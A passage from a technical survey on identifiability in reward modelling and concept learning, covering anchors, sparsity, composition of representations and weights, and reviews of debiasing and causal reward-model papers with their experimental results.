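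Only the pattern carries over, not the theorems. The test for rewards requires the analyst to know or estimate the transition probabilities. To use it for latent factors, the analyst would have to know how each session changes the distribution of the hidden factors, which is usually impossible. The theorem for latent factors instead compares the densities of one observation in two sessions, which works only if each observation determines its factors. It does not apply to rewards, because a choice does not determine a reward, and the reward does not take a new value with each observation, so there are no densities to compare.

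The premise of a shared hidden object can also be false, since two residents of the towns might want different things. The theorem of Cao and colleagues allows for this. It concludes that either no reward is consistent with both agents, or the reward is identifiable up to a constant. With two towns and two discount factors, there are four equations for four unknown state values, but the matrix has rank three. A shared reward therefore exists only if the observed choices satisfy one extra condition, which most pairs of people with different rewards would violate.

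### Anchors

The number of anchors an analyst needs depends on how many numbers remain undetermined. With one noisy agent, the analyst needs to know the reward in every state. With two suitable agents, only a constant remains undetermined, and Cao and colleagues point out that observing a reward or value in a single state would fix it. With comparisons within prompts, each prompt needs its own anchor.

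When a representation is known only up to a linear map, the number of labelled inputs needed depends on what the representation is used for. Recovering one concept that is a linear function of 768 coordinates takes the concept's exact value on 768 inputs, or 769 if the concept has an unknown offset, unless something else is known about the concept. The representations of those inputs must also be sufficiently varied.

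An option to reject both replies could anchor a reward model. Suppose annotators may answer "neither is acceptable", and this option has a reward of 0 for every prompt. The log-odds of choosing a reply over this option then equal the reply's reward. In the earlier example, annotators would reject both recipes (rewards of 2 and 1) 9 per cent of the time and both medical replies (−4 and −5) 98 per cent of the time.

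This works only if the option has the same value for every prompt. If annotators set a higher standard for medical advice, the option has some unknown value t(x), and the data determine only r(x, y) − t(x), which is as ambiguous as before. An option to express no preference does not help either, because annotators might choose it for two excellent replies or for two terrible ones.

Anchors are useful in every area, but they determine other quantities only through links that are already known. A known reward for one action determines the other rewards only because the choice rule and dynamics are known. Concept labels anchor the extractor, but they may not determine the inference layer, because a concept bottleneck model that learns this layer has no such known link. Labelling every digit was therefore not enough in the parity task with missing pairs. Bortolotti and colleagues also note that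 when two concepts are strongly correlated, the inference layer can use either one, regardless of the true rule.

### Sparsity and simplicity

When several candidates fit equally well, choosing the simplest finds the true one only if it is simpler than the others. This can be the case in dictionary learning because, if activations are combinations of a few features, replacing a feature with a mixture usually makes more entries of the code nonzero, as in the example with language and formality.

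Sparsity can distinguish a feature from a mixture because it depends on the choice of coordinates. This dependence is a weakness in a sparse probe, since whether the probe finds a property can depend on the coordinates as well as on the information in the representation. Lee and Kondor trained probes to predict a quantity that depended on products of coordinates in a 64-dimensional space, then applied random invertible linear maps and shifts to the coordinates. A full quadratic probe, rewritten for the new coordinates, gave the same scores to within about 10⁻¹¹. A sparse probe restricted to the 50 terms chosen in the old coordinates had an R² of −18.3 in the new ones, far worse than always predicting the average.

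When the choice rule and the reward are both unknown, simplicity barely distinguishes the true pair from the one with the reward reversed, and the degenerate pairs may be simpler than both.

In concept learning, the wrong answer can be simpler than the truth, as with the extractor that outputs only whether each digit is odd. Bortolotti and colleagues measured collapse on a scale where 0 means a model uses all ten values and 0.8 means it uses two. On the parity task, two models that learned the rule averaged 0.80, and the model that was given the rule averaged 0.36. On digit sums, every model averaged 0.01. The models probably had the same bias towards simplicity in both tasks, but a collapsed extractor cannot fit the sums.

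Avoiding collapse was not enough to recover the concepts. One model with a more flexible inference layer had a collapse of only 0.01 on parity, but its concept F1 was 0.49. A preference for simplicity therefore does not carry over as a general remedy. Each use requires an argument that the true solution is simpler than the others that fit, which takes prior knowledge of what the true solution is like.

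### Composition

A reward model often computes w·h(x), where h(x) is a representation of the prompt and reply and w is a list of weights. The reward can be identifiable even if neither w nor h is. Suppose comparisons and an anchor have fixed the rewards of two replies at 7 and 6. Both models below give these rewards.

| Quantity | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| h(reply 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
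| h(reply 2) | (1, 3) | (4, 3) |
| w | (3, 1) | (3, −2) |
| Rewards of replies 1 and 2 | 7 and 6 | 7 and 6 |
| Rewards with P's weights | 7 and 6 | 10 and 15 |

Q's representation is P's with the second coordinate added to the first. Any invertible matrix A can transform the representation without changing the rewards if the weights are adjusted to match, since (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = w·h. But applying P's weights to Q's representation gives rewards of 10 and 15, which reverses the preference.

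The weights are also misleading on their own. Suppose the second coordinate, which is the same in both models, measures length. Its weight is 1 in P and −2 in Q, so longer replies seem to score higher under P but lower under Q. The weights differ because each gives the effect of adding length while that model's own first coordinate stays constant. Increasing the length by 1 while keeping Q's first coordinate constant lowers P's first coordinate by 1. This reduces P's score by 3, and the added length raises it by 1, so the net change is −2, the same as Q's weight.

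A reward determines h(x) even less precisely than up to a linear map. Because a reward model has only one output, Sevetlidis's construction also applies to it, so one can append any quantity to h(x) and give it a weight of 0 without changing the reward.

Weights can be reused if they are transformed along with the representation. Lee and Kondor trained probes on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B and used unlabelled texts to align the probes' directions with those in Mistral-7B. Without any labels for Mistral, the toxicity probe had an AUC of 0.926 on Mistral, compared with 0.976 on Qwen. The jailbreaking probe's AUC fell from 0.974 to 0.669. On a network with random weights, the two scores were 0.580 and 0.522. The exact theorem does not cover this transfer because Qwen and Mistral make different predictions. Each transferred probe therefore needs its own test.

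The composition result applies wherever the evidence depends on the combination of two hidden parts. A change in a concept extractor can be offset by a change in the learned inference layer, and the same is true of a reward and an unknown choice rule, or a dictionary and its codes. Problems arise when someone keeps one part and replaces the other, as when the ambulance used the car's concept extractor with a new traffic rule. An assistant that infers a person's reward and then pursues it with a better choice rule faces the same problem, because behaviour alone does not separate the person's reward from their choice rule.

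### Causal methods applied to reward models

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses causal representation learning to remove biases from reward models. It assumes that two kinds of latent factors generate each prompt and reply. Spurious factors depend on a recorded variable S, such as reply length, and the others are independent of S. The paper aims to recover the independent factors as a block, up to an invertible function, and train a reward model on them. This is a sensible use of composition, because a newly trained reward model can adapt to whatever form the block takes.

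Their first theorem is that the block is identifiable if S affects the spurious factors richly enough. They say that two values of S can be enough, but this seems wrong for continuous factors. Suppose z is a reply's quality and v is its verbosity, which is independent of z and Gaussian with variance 1. Let v have mean 0 when S = 0 and mean 1 when S = 1. The two distributions of v are mirror images about ½, so (v − ½)² has the same distribution in both cases. The rival factor z + (v − ½)² is therefore also independent of S, although it depends on verbosity. Together with v, it determines z, so a model built on it fits all the data.

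More values of S would exclude this rival, but no finite number of them would satisfy the assumption if the spurious factors are continuous. The assumption requires every event that depends on the spurious factors to have different probabilities under at least two values of S. By a theorem of Lyapunov, however, for any finite number of values, some event that depends on these factors has probability ½ under all of them.

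The other theorem does not require S and treats annotators as environments. Each annotator's reward is a linear function of a few factors, and the theorem recovers the factors that all annotators share. If one annotator uses factors 1 to 4 and another uses 3 to 5, the shared factors are 3 and 4. The shared factors are the unbiased ones only if every annotator uses all the unbiased factors and no bias is common to everyone. For example, if all annotators favoured long replies, length would be counted as an unbiased factor.

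The experiments test only the method that uses S. In a simulation with two values of S and 20,000 samples for each, the true and recovered blocks predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83. Two values do not satisfy the theorem's assumption, so inductive bias may partly explain this result.

In one test on text, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to replies so that agreeing with the user was correlated with being correct in the training data. They weakened this correlation in the test data. In another test, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the test sets.

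| Reward model | Agreement with the user | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the recovered block | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| With an invariance penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The method did best in both tests, though its accuracy was still modest. On the shoe reviews, a reward model trained on all the recovered factors, including the spurious ones, reached an accuracy of 0.55. Discarding the spurious factors added only 0.05, so most of the gain over the ordinary model came from the new representation as a whole. But discarding them also reduced a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

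Kobalczyk and van der Schaar carry over the conditions under which causal effects are identifiable from observational data. One is overlap, which requires every combination of the relevant features to occur. Another is that prompts do not differ systematically between the kinds of people who judge the replies. This condition fails when users write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, may ask more specialised questions and also prefer more technical answers.

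To test overlap, they defined a reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, using scores from the UltraFeedback dataset. They trained reward models on 15,000 pairs of replies, varying the correlation between the two features. Only pairs in which one reply is more truthful and the other follows instructions better show the relative weights. If the features are Gaussian, such pairs make up half of all pairs at a correlation of 0 but 14 per cent at 0.9.

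As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar new pairs fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent. On pairs where the features disagreed, it fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that the weights remain identifiable at any correlation below 1, so this experiment shows how weak variation reduces accuracy when data are limited. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the problem is realistic.

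Their second experiment used prompts written to test either helpfulness or harmlessness, with labels for both objectives, some of them synthetic. They varied how often the prompt's type matched the annotator's objective in training and compared three reward models. The first was a plain model that received the objective as an extra input. The second had a separate head for each objective, and the third was an adversarial version of the second that also penalised representations that revealed the objective. The table gives accuracy on prompts whose type did not match the objective.

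| Matching prompts in training | Plain (%) | Separate heads (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 80% | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

The adversarial model did best whenever the training data included some mismatched prompts. When the data included none, it did worst, as one might expect when no evidence separates the type of prompt from the objective. On matching prompts, however, the adversarial model trained without mismatched prompts was the most accurate of the three, at 68.4 per cent, compared with 67.9 for separate heads and 64.1 for the plain model. A test on data like the training data would therefore have ranked the three models in the opposite order.
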